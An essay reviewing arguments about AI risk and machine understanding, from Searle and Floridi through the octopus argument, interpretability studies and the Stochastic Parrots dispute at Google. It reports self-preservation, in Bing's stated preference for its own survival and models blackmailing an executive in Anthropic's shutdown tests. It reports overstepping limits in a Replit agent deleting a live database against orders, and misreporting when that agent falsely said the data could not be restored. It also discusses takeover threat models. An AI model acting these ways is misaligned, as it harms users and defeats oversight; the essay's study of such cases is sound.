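The other book under review was *The 4th Revolution* by Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information at Oxford. Searle took Floridi to believe in machine intelligence. Floridi objected in a letter, which The New York Review of Books printed with Searle's reply. He wrote that digital systems cannot think or know, and that the pressing problem is what our surroundings increasingly enable them to do.

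The following spring Floridi, in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence Is H.A.L.*, mocked both sides. He thought true AI was logically possible but "utterly implausible", and he found concern about superintelligence laughable. H.A.L. stands for "Humanity At Large", because he expected the serious harm to come from people misusing technology. He also called the fear of superintelligence "irresponsibly distracting" from poverty, terrorism and environmental disaster, a charge that later critics also made.

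Floridi predicted that before July 16, 2018, no program would win the gold medal in the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for human. He offered to eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if one did. No program won it, but a bet lasting about three years could not support his claim that humans would remain the problem "for the foreseeable future".

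Floridi's other evidence is now out of date. In *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, Floridi (2016) wrote that existing technologies were no more a step towards full AI than climbing a tree is a step towards the moon. As an example, he cited a contest in which a judge said that a car could not fit in a parking space "because it was too small" and asked what was too small. The program that won that year's consolation prize replied that it was not a walking encyclopaedia. Language models now answer such questions easily. If they still understand nothing, as Floridi could say, then the program's silly reply was never good evidence for his view.

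Floridi had a better argument about where machines succeed. Carmakers build factories around industrial robots rather than releasing the robots into the world, and Floridi thought other smart devices also worked because people had adapted the world to them. This explained the technology of 2016 well, but it is a weak reason for calm. People have also adapted banking, communications and power grids to software, so a system that is competent only in such places could still do enormous damage. Floridi's *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* later described AI as successful agency without intelligence and still dismissed takeover scenarios as distracting or irresponsible, but if agency can succeed without intelligence, a machine's lack of intelligence doesn't protect people from it.

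The roboticist Rodney Brooks and the psychologist Steven Pinker also dismissed the fear, on somewhat different grounds. MIRI, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, quotes both in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015). Brooks thought that people had confused recent advances with the far harder task of building "sentient volitional intelligence", and that we would be lucky to have AI with "the intentionality of a lizard" within thirty years. Pinker argued that intelligence does not bring a desire for power, and that people who fear a takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto machines. The argument that machines lack minds continued after ChatGPT's release. A post on Oxford University Press's blog (2024) conceded that ever faster and more complex computation has potential dangers, but said they come from "neither sentience nor intelligence" and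 called it a category mistake to attribute thought to programs.

### What a chess program shows

Bostrom had answered Searle in the book under review, in two passages that Searle did not mention. As MIRI points out, Bostrom defined superintelligence in a way that left open whether it would be conscious. In a footnote, he also disagreed with Searle about whether a machine could have "true intentionality", meaning thoughts that are really about things, and added that the question "seems irrelevant to the concerns of this book".

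Searle's own example explains why Bostrom thought consciousness irrelevant. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Searle objected that Deep Blue did not literally play chess, because it was not conscious of the game, the board or anything else. Whether or not he was right, a traditional chess program picks its moves the same way. It lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, and so on for several turns. It scores each resulting position with a formula that counts things like pieces and the safety of the king. Then it picks the move that leads to the best score, assuming that the opponent makes the best replies.

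Suppose a chess program compares two moves. If it captures a pawn, one reply leads to a score of +1, and another captures its queen and leads to −8. If it retreats the queen instead, the replies lead to 0 and +1. The program retreats because the worst score after that move is 0 rather than −8. A spectator might say that it saw the trap and wanted to save its queen. Searle would answer that it didn't see or want anything. But an opponent who set traps for the program on that basis would keep losing.

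The program would protect its queen even if the formula scored only wins and losses, provided it could search far enough ahead, because it would rarely win without one. Bostrom and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expect capable systems that act in the world to behave similarly, because whatever a system's objective is, it will usually do better if it keeps running and has more resources. A good enough planner would therefore tend to secure both, even with no fear of death or love of power. This reasoning is also a reply to Pinker. In the *New York Times*, Russell (2019) compared saying that we could always just switch such a system off to saying that we could always just play better moves than a superhuman chess program.

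In *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, a sympathetic summary of Searle's essay, Levine maintains that computers are no more likely to rise up than tables and chairs, because they won't want anything. But a chess program, unlike a table, searches for ways to reach a goal, and it does so without wanting anything. The ability to search and plan makes a system hard to stop.

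In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) asks readers to imagine analyzing a program's code and finding that the program, when run, will form and carry out a plan that destroys the human race. If they were then told that running the code would also create a conscious mind, their prediction would stay the same, because they based it on the code. Russell concludes that "it's competence, not consciousness, that matters".

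In a reply to Brooks and others that MIRI quotes, Russell also gave a mathematical reason why a competent system might do harm that nobody wanted. If an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the best solution will often push the others to extreme values. For example, a program might set a factory's output and emissions, with an objective that counts only output. If every extra unit of emissions allows even slightly more output, the program will set emissions as high as possible, without any hostility toward the people who breathe the air.

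Software has caused harm on a small scale without malice and without anyone intending it. In 2012, defective trading software at Knight Capital made millions of automated decisions in 45 minutes and lost the firm $440 million.

The chess example shows that dangerous competence does not require a mind, but it leaves open whether anyone will build a system that competent in the open world and whether such a system's objective would conflict with ours. Deep Blue never tried to prevent anyone from unplugging it, because its model of the world contained only the board. MIRI concedes that planning in the open world might require consciousness. Searle can't easily use that possibility as a defence, since he assumes in the Chinese Room argument that a program without understanding could perform perfectly.

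### The defence from human responsibility

Searle could still say that no machine does harm "all by itself", because people build it, choose its objective and switch it on. He wrote in 1980 that our tools are extensions of our purposes. On this reading, Knight Capital's software was not a rogue agent, because people wrote it, failed to test it properly and connected it to the stock market. Talk of a machine's intentions might help such people escape blame, as Gebru and Mitchell also feared in the LaMDA affair.

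Searle's best defence is that someone will be responsible for what a machine does, and as a claim about blame it is mostly right. But it doesn't reduce the danger, because people can be responsible for any amount of harm they cause through carelessness, as well as for harm they intend. If the builders of a very capable system are responsible for what it does, they have a duty to find out what it will do before they switch it on. Bostrom was asking for research on that problem. Searle's defence is therefore a good argument for AI safety work, though he presented his essay as a reason not to worry.

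It may also be hard to say who is responsible. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asked whom we should blame if an autonomous weapon committed what would normally be a war crime. He considered the programmers, the commanding officer and the machine itself, and found none a satisfactory answer. The more a system's choices depend on what it has learned, the less its makers can predict them, and it makes no sense to punish a machine. Outside war the problem is probably smaller, because the law can make a company pay for damage its product does even if nobody proves the company was at fault. But liability only works if somebody survives to enforce it and the damage is small enough for the company to pay for.

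*John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (The Hedgehog Review, 2014) argued instead that wrongly attributing minds to machines is a greater danger than any future machine with a real mind.

### When the imitation is the danger

The chess argument would apply to any powerful planner, including one that had never seen human writing. Another reply to Searle begins with imitation. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, agreed with him that chatbots have no beliefs or intentions in the literal sense, and proposed describing a chatbot as playing a part. The developer places hidden text describing a helpful assistant before the conversation, and the model continues the text as such a character would. But the conversation can change the part. The training text is full of novels and film scripts, so the available parts include the jealous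 lover and the AI that attacks humans to save itself. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot reportedly wrote that, if it had to choose between a user's survival and its own, "I would probably choose my own".

Shanahan and his colleagues did not think this revealed a hidden self. They compared the model to a player of twenty questions who never picks an object. A chatbot asked to think of an object can give consistent answers without having settled on one. If the user regenerates the final answer, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well. In the same way, the model keeps many possible characters open and narrows them down as the conversation proceeds.

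"Role Play with Large Language Models" warns against taking too much comfort from the idea that a model is merely acting a part. If software lets the model send email or use a bank account, its role-played actions have real consequences. Someone tricked into sending money would find little consolation in knowing that the system "was only playing a role". Even if Searle was right about minds, his premise that a threat needs real motives fails here, because convincingly imitating a motive can lead to the same act.

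Imitating a harmful agent is most clearly equivalent to being one when the harm takes a single act. A long campaign of sabotage requires a system to keep the same aim across many situations, and a model that never settles on a character may stop playing the part when the context changes. But this protection is fragile. Shanahan and his colleagues note that a chatbot playing twenty questions could record its chosen object in a monologue hidden from the user. An agent, which is a model given tools to act with, could record a plan in the same way.

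The role-play account also suggests how to catch a deceptive system without deciding whether it has intentions. If a model is making things up, its answers will vary widely when a tester asks the same question many times. If it is playing a deceiver, its answers may be consistent within one conversation but differ between conversations, because a good lie depends on what the listener knows. Shanahan and his colleagues imagine a chatbot playing a crooked car dealer, which a tester can expose by posing as two buyers who know different things about a car, since it will mislead one about the car's age and the other about its mileage.

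They were writing about base models, which have not undergone reinforcement learning, and said such training might blur the distinction between the model and its characters. A model rewarded for completing tasks may pursue those tasks more steadily than a model improvising a character would. They also cited an experiment by Ethan Perez and colleagues in which some training from human feedback made models express a stronger desire for self-preservation. Shanahan has since allowed, in *Large Language Models*, a summary of his work, that further development could gradually make it legitimate to say such systems literally have beliefs, but the danger does not depend on when that happens.

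In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a report on tests of 16 models from several companies. In one test, a model managing email at a fictional firm could read that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Models from every developer sometimes blackmailed the executive. The researchers had arranged the scenario to leave few other options, and Anthropic said it knew of no such case in real use, so the results are weak evidence of how often this would happen. They also don't show whether the models had a goal of their own or were continuing a familiar kind of story. But even if Claude Opus 4 was playing a part, it chose blackmail much more often when it wrote that the situation was real (55% of the time) than when it wrote that it was in a test (7%).

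A month later Jason Lemkin, a software investor, reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his live database, although he had told it to change nothing. The agent had then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion, called it unacceptable and announced new safeguards. The damage was real but small and reversible, and the deletion looks more like a mistake than sabotage. Searle's defence fits the case well, since a company took responsibility for its product. But Replit added the safeguards only after the deletion, and with a more capable system that could be too late.

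## The octopus argument and its test sentences

Searle assumed that the man in the Chinese Room gives perfect answers, so no evidence about what computers can do could have proved him wrong. In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a version of the imitation claim that evidence could disprove. Their paper *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, and that its answers will eventually show this. Bender told Quanta Magazine (2025) that she kept having the same argument on Twitter with people who insisted that language models understand. Koller suggested writing a peer-reviewed paper to end the argument. Instead, the argument got much bigger after the paper won an award at the field's main conference in July 2020.

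### Meaning as a relation

Bender and Koller define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. They write this relation as M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of possible expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, the purposes for which people speak. Each pair (e, i) in M joins an expression to an intent. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e in a given context. They also recognize a standing meaning, which an expression keeps in every context. The standing meaning of "It's cold in here" is about temperature, but the speaker may intend you to close the window.

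The argument from these definitions can be set out as follows:

1. A language model, as Bender and Koller use the term, is a system trained only to predict strings of text.
2. Its training text contains expressions but not the intents behind them, so it sees only one half of each pair.
3. That half does not reveal the other half to a system that doesn't already know the language.
4. So the system "has a priori no way to learn meaning", however much text it is given.

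The argument is narrower than people often assume. Bender and Koller allowed that a system might learn some meaning if its training data also connected language to the world. They did not object to computers as such, whereas Searle thought no program could be enough for understanding.

Most critics object to the step from text to intents. Text does not contain intents in the sense that nobody can point to one on the page. But people wrote the text because they had intents about a world with a definite structure, and this leaves traces in what they write. The definitions don't settle whether a learner could infer intents from those traces.

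### The octopus, the catapult and the bear

Bender and Koller illustrated their claim with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. He has never seen the islands and knows no English, but he is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time he can predict how B will reply to A. One day O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A himself. He manages small talk well enough. Then A sets him two harder tasks:

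- She invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks what B thinks. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so he falls back on something B often said, such as "Cool idea, great job!" A may accept this, but only because she supplies the meaning herself.
- An angry bear chases her. She grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O has nothing useful to say, and A would find him out if the bear did not get her first.

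Bender and Koller also described tests with stricter conditions. A model trained on Java programs, with no examples of their inputs or outputs, should be unable to say what a program will print. A model trained on text and photographs, with nothing connecting the two, should be unable to answer questions about a picture.

In an appendix, Bender and Koller (2020) gave GPT-2 a version of the bear message and printed its continuations. Bender's lecture slides *ChatGP-why* (2023) show two GPT-2 replies to a plea from a person who has only a stick to fend off a bear: "The bear is chasing me!" and "You're not going to get away with this!"

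The paper's clearest prediction is in a second appendix. Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals". It gave wrong answers or no answer, and they wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM". They thus extended their conclusion from one weak model to all models trained only on text, including future ones.

Julian Michael, then a doctoral student at Bender's university, wrote the most careful early reply, *To Dissect an Octopus*. He pointed out that GPT-2, as a base model, only continued text. "The bear is chasing me!" is a poor answer to a plea for help, but it could easily be the next line of a story. The failures were therefore weak evidence about what GPT-2 had learned, and Michael argued that they might show only that nobody had prompted it properly.

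### What later models did with the prompts

OpenAI announced GPT-3, a model more than 100 times as large as GPT-2, some weeks before Bender and Koller presented their paper. OpenAI had trained it only to predict text, so it was a pure language model by Bender and Koller's definition. Given a few worked examples, it added two-digit numbers almost without error and got about 80% of three-digit sums right, but only about 10% of five-digit sums. OpenAI's researchers searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit problems and found fewer than 1% of them, so the model could not have memorized most of the answers to those three-digit problems.

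The blogger Gwern Branwen tried several of the paper's own prompts on GPT-3 that summer. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, GPT-3 got the arithmetic right and, with some cajoling, produced reasonable-sounding advice about the bear. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that he had tested GPT-3 at about the same time, expecting it to fail his logic questions and turn out to be "a party trick". After several attempts, he had to admit to his group that it was much more than that.

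A model that completes "three plus five equals eight" may only be repeating a sentence that appears all over the web, but that also makes the sentence a strange example of something no pure language model could do. Small models trained from scratch are better evidence. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, treats the arithmetic claim as a failed prediction and cites experiments by Nayoung Lee and colleagues, who trained small networks on strings such as "128+367=495". From the form of the sums alone, without being shown any objects to count, the networks learned to add numbers that were not in the training examples. They learned much faster when the answer was written backwards, starting with the units, as people do when they add by hand.

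The prediction was that a pure language model could not do even the simplest sum, so later errors on harder arithmetic do not show that it was right. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist, reported in late 2023 that the latest GPT models became very bad at multiplication once the numbers had three or four digits. *Semantic Deception* (2025) describes a test in which OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model now well out of date, correctly worked out that it should add 34825 and 6071 but answered 9496 instead of 40896. The summary of its reasoning also mentioned Paris, apparently in answer to a question about the capital of France. This was a single example, as the paper says. Such failures suggest that a model's arithmetic can be fragile, and perhaps that irrelevant meanings can disturb it.

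The bear example is harder to judge. Michael thought Gwern's result missed the point, because the example was meant to show B's ability to deal with something new, not to recall official advice about bears. He also noted how carefully Gwern had to word the prompt. But most people who can tell you what to do about a bear know it only from reading or being told. The prompt also has no single right answer. The usual advice is to fight back against a black bear but play dead if a grizzly attacks, so a sensible B would first ask what kind of bear it was.

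A current AI assistant will give plausible advice about the bear and suggest improvements to a coconut catapult. This is not a clean test either, because companies train these assistants on human judgments, and often on images, as well as on text. Commercial models also cannot settle the Java and photograph cases, because their training data includes programs with sample outputs and pictures with captions. The predictions about those two cases remain largely untested and may well be true.

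### What researchers found inside models

A model might still reach correct answers through shallow tricks, so it matters what happens inside the model when it answers. Experiments on this have become much better since 2020.

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in games of Othello. A player in this board game captures the opponent's discs by trapping them in a line and flipping them to the player's own colour, so whether a move is legal depends on the whole position. The training data listed each move only as the name of a square, such as "E3", and included neither the rules nor a description of the board. After training on about 20 million computer-generated games, the model made an illegal move roughly once in 10,000 predictions. It did almost as well when the researchers left a quarter of the possible games out of the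 training data and tested it on those.

The researchers then trained a probe, a small separate network, to read from Othello-GPT's internal activity whether each square was empty, black or white. It was wrong on 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for a probe trained the same way on an untrained model. To check whether Othello-GPT was using this information, they altered its internal activity so that the probe would read one disc as flipped. The model's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board. This worked even for positions that no sequence of legal moves could produce.

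The Othello experiment is about as close to the octopus thought experiment as a real test can get. A model trained only on sequences of moves had recovered the state of the board and used it to predict legal moves. But Othello is a small game with exact rules, and 20 million games describe it far more completely than human writing describes an object like a coconut.

In less tidy settings, good predictions can come from a bad model of the world. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained a model on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. It nearly always proposed legal turns, but the street map implied by its predictions contained streets that do not exist. When the researchers forced it to take detours, its performance fell sharply. In 2025, Vafa and other colleagues trained a model that predicted the orbits of planets very well. They then trained it a little further to predict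 the forces between the bodies, but the law of gravity implied by its answers was nonsensical and differed between samples of data.

Guerzhoy's main argument compares the octopus to early astronomers, who watched lights move across the sky without knowing what caused the movement. They found better theories partly by preferring simple ones, and he sees no reason in principle why an octopus could not do the same. The orbit experiment suggests that learning to predict does not automatically lead to such theories. The model behaved more like an astronomer who keeps adding epicycles, the small extra circles that made old theories of the heavens fit the data, than like Newton. But the experiment tested only one kind of network and training, so it does not refute Guerzhoy's claim about what is possible in principle.

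Two studies from 2025 traced how language models add. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark examined three models, including GPT-J, which its developers had trained only to predict text. The models represent a number partly by its position on a helix, a spiral that winds round at several rates, for example once every ten numbers. To add two numbers, they combine the two rotations, much as one works out that four hours after nine o'clock is one o'clock. The researchers measured how well such a curve fitted the models' internal activity, then replaced parts of that activity with values from the curve. This largely preserved the right answers, which showed that the method was real. It was also unreliable in GPT-J, which got about 80% of sums of two numbers below 100 right.

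In March 2025 Anthropic published similar work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its researchers built a more readable substitute for parts of the model, used it to trace which internal features contributed to an answer, and checked the results by switching features off or on in the model itself. For 36 + 59 they found two parallel paths. One estimated the rough size of the answer, and the other computed that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. The feature for the last digits also became active in very different texts, such as a list of references where the model had to predict a journal's year from its volume number. When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it imitated human explanations and described carrying the one, the method taught in schools, although it had not added the numbers that way.

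The same researchers looked at how Claude writes a rhyming couplet. Given a line that ended "had to grab it", the model produced "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line, although the researchers had expected it to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end. When they suppressed "rabbit", it wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led sensibly to "green" but did not rhyme. The word planned for the end of the line influenced the words before it, so "it only predicts the next word" is a misleading account of how the model chooses that word.

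### Whether structure amounts to meaning

These experiments don't show that a model's words are about anything, and defenders of Bender and Koller's paper can accept all of them. An internal Othello board is still a pattern of numbers. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) observes that, on Bender and Koller's account, systems that deal only with forms fail to understand "by definition". If meaning is a link to communicative intent, a system with no access to intents won't acquire meaning, however many sums it gets right.

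*The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) objects that critics of language models use words like "understanding" and "meaning" as if each named a single thing. The objection has some force. Knowing that rope can tie sticks together, knowing which object in front of you is the rope, and wanting a friend to survive a bear attack are three different things. Text might be enough for a model to acquire the first but be useless for the third.

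Text alone also seems to give a model much of what it needs to connect words with things. In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed models a few examples of what a word referred to in a simple world described in text, such as a grid with a mark on its left side for "left". They then tested the models on related words, such as "right". Smaller models struggled, but the largest GPT-3 could often apply words whose reference it had not been shown. It had apparently learned how direction words relate to each other, so a few examples were enough for it to connect the others to the grid. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reviews evidence that models trained separately on text, images, sound and brain signals arrange concepts in similar ways, and concludes that text by itself can encode "implicit grounding". This explains how an octopus could know a great deal about rope. It may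 not satisfy Bender and Koller, because a model could arrange its concepts in the same way as one trained on images without having anything that links those concepts to particular things in the world.

Bender's later thought experiment is about that missing label. In the slides she asks whether you could learn Thai alone in the National Library of Thailand, with unlimited time and Thai food, if someone had removed every document with pictures or non-Thai text. She argues that only strategies that bring in outside information would work, such as finding the translation of a book you already know well. She is probably right that you would need some such clue. But the example also suggests that one familiar book might let you learn to read the rest of the library, in which case most of the information was in the form alone. She adds that babies need interaction with other people to learn a language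 and do not learn one from television or radio alone. That is good evidence about babies, but it doesn't show what a very different learner can extract from trillions of words.

### Which parts of the argument failed

The claim that no pure language model could complete "Three plus five equals" was false, and GPT-3 had shown this by the time of the conference. Bender and Koller's wider prediction, that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test", has not been refuted and perhaps never could be. Michael noticed that this makes it weak. The prediction is only that some test exists which will expose the system, so a model could pass a thousand tests without refuting it. He therefore read the octopus as an illustration of what text lacks rather than as a forecast. Bender supported that reading in the online discussion of the paper, where she wrote that the point was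 not really whether O could fool A. This is a fair defence of the paper's main thesis, but it means that the bear and catapult examples are useless as evidence about what AI systems will be able to do.

Companies have also stopped building the kind of system the argument is about, at least for public use. The later stages of training connect text to something outside it, and people's ratings of replies carry at least some information about intent. So the successes of today's models do not refute the strict argument, which would need further support to apply to them. Bender continued to apply it at a public debate in March 2025, reported in the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025). She said that language models are trained only on the form of words and that a chatbot makes sense only because we make sense of it. Her opponent, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, replied that one has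 to judge a system's understanding by probing how deep it can go. They were using different definitions of understanding, so better models will not narrow their disagreement.

The octopus reached a much larger audience through New York Magazine's *You Are Not a Parrot*, a profile of Bender. It opens with "Nobody likes an I-told-you-so" and lists events that followed her paper, including Bing's creepy love letters and ChatGPT's "perfectly decent college essays". The love letters fit her warning that people would read a mind into fluent text, but the essays fit her argument much less well, because hard questions were supposed to expose the octopus.

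For judging risk, the failed prediction mattered more than the definition. A's last request was for a way to make a weapon from whatever she had. It would have been reassuring, at least about systems trained on text, if none could ever plan such a thing. Sam Bowman, then at New York University, told Quanta Magazine that the message "there's nothing to see here" divided the field when he was concluding that larger models would become powerful general systems and the stakes would rise. He now works at Anthropic, and Michael became an AI alignment researcher. The surviving part of the octopus argument concerns whether a model means what it writes and, like Searle's argument, sets no limit on what the model can do.

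## The "Stochastic Parrots" paper and the dismissals at Google

Bender soon used the octopus argument in a paper about harm. In September 2020 Timnit Gebru, who led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, asked Bender whether she had written anything on the ethics of large language models. She hadn't, so they wrote a paper together. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) asked whether such models could be too big, and gave the imitation claim its most famous name. The paper also names Angelina McMillan-Major, a graduate student whom Bender brought in, and Mitchell, who appears as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" after Google ordered its employees to take their names off. Bender (2022), in lecture slides also titled *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, credits three more collaborators whose names are missing from the published version.

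"Stochastic Parrots" compiles other researchers' findings on four problems and reports no new experiments. The problems are the energy and money that models consume, training data that nobody has examined, misdirected research, and fluent text that readers mistake for a person's words. The first two would be problems even if the models understood everything they read.

### Energy, training data and research effort

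Most of the energy figures came from a 2019 study by Emma Strubell and colleagues. They estimated that training one translation model, including an automated search for the best network design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for the average person. Training Google's model BERT once took about as much energy as a flight across the United States. Raising a translation system's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, by only 0.1 points cost about $150,000 in computing.

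Rising seas may put the Maldives under water by 2100. Bender and colleagues asked whether it was fair for Maldivians to suffer the environmental harm of ever larger English models when nobody was building similar ones for Dhivehi, their language. The imitation claim is only indirectly relevant to this question, because the pollution is harder to justify if the models only imitate.

Bigger models also need more text than anyone can read. "Stochastic Parrots" showed that even an enormous sample of the web does not represent everybody, because each step of collection narrows it. OpenAI gathered GPT-2's training text by following links from Reddit, and a 2016 survey had found that 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. For GPT-3, OpenAI filtered a much larger crawl of the web by keeping pages that resembled GPT-2's training text. The builders of another collection threw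 out every page containing any of about 400 words, most of them related to sex. That removes pornography, but also pages by and for LGBTQ people that use some of the same words.

Biased training text has measurable effects. BERT, for example, associated phrases about disabled people with more negative words. "Stochastic Parrots" also warned of "value-lock", in which a model keeps repeating the attitudes of the period its text came from. It advised developers to budget for documentation from the start and collect only as much text as they could document. This advice doesn't depend on the claim that models merely imitate, since people who understand what they read still pick up prejudices from it. And when a model sorts job applications, its biases can keep someone from being hired even if it generates no text that anyone could misread.

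The complaint about research effort, by contrast, depends almost entirely on the claim that language models only imitate. "Stochastic Parrots" reported that about 26% of a sample of papers from leading conferences since 2018 cited BERT, and much of this work tested language models on benchmarks for understanding. The paper said that "no actual language understanding is taking place" in such systems. It cited the octopus paper and experiments in which models lost their advantage once testers removed accidental clues from the questions. If that was right, the field was putting a lot of effort into work that led away from its goal. The models of 2019 did rely on accidental clues, but those experiments could not show that later models would need the same help.

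### Fluent text that nobody answers for

The paper defines a stochastic parrot as a system for "haphazardly stitching together" bits of language from its training data, based on how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" means that chance plays a part, so the output need not repeat any passage word for word. The paper argues that such text is produced without an intent to communicate, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind, and that readers supply the meaning themselves.

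"Stochastic Parrots" gave several examples of how this could go wrong. Extremists could fill a recruitment forum with posts from invented sympathizers, and two researchers had already got GPT-3 to write in the voice of a conspiracy theorist. Israeli police had arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them". Such errors might be harder to notice in longer, more fluent translations. People could also extract personal information that a model had memorized, a risk that the paper said "doesn't hinge on seeming coherence".

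These examples depend less on the imitation claim than the title suggests. A mistranslation is dangerous if it looks right, whether or not the model understands the text. Invented sympathizers would probably recruit more people if the model did understand its targets. The examples mainly share a lack of anyone accountable for the text. "Stochastic Parrots" comes close to making this point in a footnote, which proposes distinguishing real communicative intent from mere steering of a model by asking whether the system, or the organization deploying it, is accountable for the truth of the output. But a company could become accountable by signing a contract, without changing the model. The imitation claim matters most for readers who treat confident prose as a sign of knowledge, because a system that understood its subject would deserve some of that trust.

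The paper advised teams to hold "pre-mortems", in which they imagine that a project has failed and work out why, and to consult the people a system might hurt. It did not discuss whether AI might escape human control. Before Gebru joined Google, she wrote that she was "not worried about machines taking over the world" but about groupthink, insularity and arrogance among AI researchers. She was already well known for research showing that facial recognition was less accurate for women and people of colour. She was therefore concentrating on present harms before the paper, and the imitation claim gave her another argument for doing so.

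### How Gebru and Mitchell left Google

*What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021, *Wired*) gives the fullest account. Google's managers knew about the paper by October 2020, when Jeff Dean, the head of research, told Gebru that he "would definitely learn from reading it". But a week before Thanksgiving, Megan Kacholia, a vice president, told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. Kacholia gave Gebru's manager a list of objections and told him to read it to Gebru without handing it over. According to Gebru's notes, one objection was that the paper treated topics "casually" and another was that it painted too bleak a picture.

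On December 1 Gebru sent two emails. In one, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open process for the future. Otherwise she would leave once her team was stable enough. In the other, sent to an internal list for women at Google Brain, the company's main AI lab, she told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity "because it doesn't make a difference" and accused Google of silencing marginalized people. Kacholia rejected the offer the next day. She wrote that the end of Gebru's employment "should happen faster than your email reflects", and cited the email to the list as conduct unfit for a manager.

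Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* prints that second email and Dean's message to staff. Dean wrote that the authors had shared the paper only a day before its deadline, although Google required two weeks for review. He said the paper ignored newer research on making models more efficient and less biased, and that Gebru had resigned. Gebru said Google had fired her, and she blamed racism, sexism and censorship. Fortune (2020) reported that members of her team also disputed Dean's account.

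Gebru and Google largely agree about what the emails contained. Gebru said she would leave at a later date if Google refused her conditions. Google set an earlier date and gave her conduct as a reason, so "dismissal" seems a better word than "resignation".

Missing citations are a less believable reason for blocking the paper, since authors normally just add them. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) found that the draft had 128 references and did mention some work on smaller models and on measuring bias. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material, "never for the quality of the literature review".

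Simonite could not establish who decided to block the paper or why. Some people at Google suspected commercial motives, others a turf war with other ethics teams or managers' impatience with Gebru after earlier conflicts. The popular story that Google fired her for calling its models parrots is therefore partly a guess. In his email, Dean objected to the passages on energy and bias, which don't rely on the imitation claim, and did not mention parrots.

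By mid-December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition against the dismissal, according to MIT Technology Review (2020). Mitchell ran a script to retrieve notes from her work email about incidents she considered discriminatory. Google suspended her in January and fired her on February 19, 2021, saying she had broken its code of conduct and taken confidential documents. Her lawyers said Google fired her for raising concerns about race and gender.

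Dean apologized for how he had handled Gebru's exit, and Google began grading executives partly on workforce diversity, as NDTV reported. But the company also gave its lawyers and product teams more say over papers on sensitive topics. Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, complained that company lawyers had altered another paper on language models to play down the problems it reported. He compared this to "Big Brother stepping in".

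In her December 2020 interview with MIT Technology Review, Gebru called for more research independent of both companies and the US military. On December 2, 2021, exactly a year after her departure, she launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) with $3.7 million from several foundations. DAIR is still running five years later. The notes for *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), an episode of Bender and Alex Hanna's podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, include an invitation to its anniversary party. Mitchell joined Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and became its chief ethics scientist.

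### Influence on research

The paper is among the most cited in AI ethics. Bender, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Unsafe AI for Education*, counted more than 8,000 citations. But citations don't show that anyone changed what they did, and most of the practices the paper recommended had been proposed earlier. Gebru had already proposed datasheets, which record what a dataset contains and how its makers collected it. In January 2019 she, Mitchell and others had introduced model cards, which state where a model works well and where it fails, and Google's cloud division had adopted them. Strubell's energy estimates also predated the paper. The paper's contribution was to combine these concerns and apply them to language models just before the models became famous.

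The clearest trace of the paper's influence is at Google itself. Bender's list of press coverage includes a Bloomberg headline from April 2022, "Google Paper Cites Research at Center of Its Staff Firestorm". That month Google described PaLM, a new language model with 540 billion parameters, in a paper that cited "Stochastic Parrots" and included a datasheet, a model card and an estimate that training had emitted about 271 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Google might well have included all three anyway, since it already had the methods.

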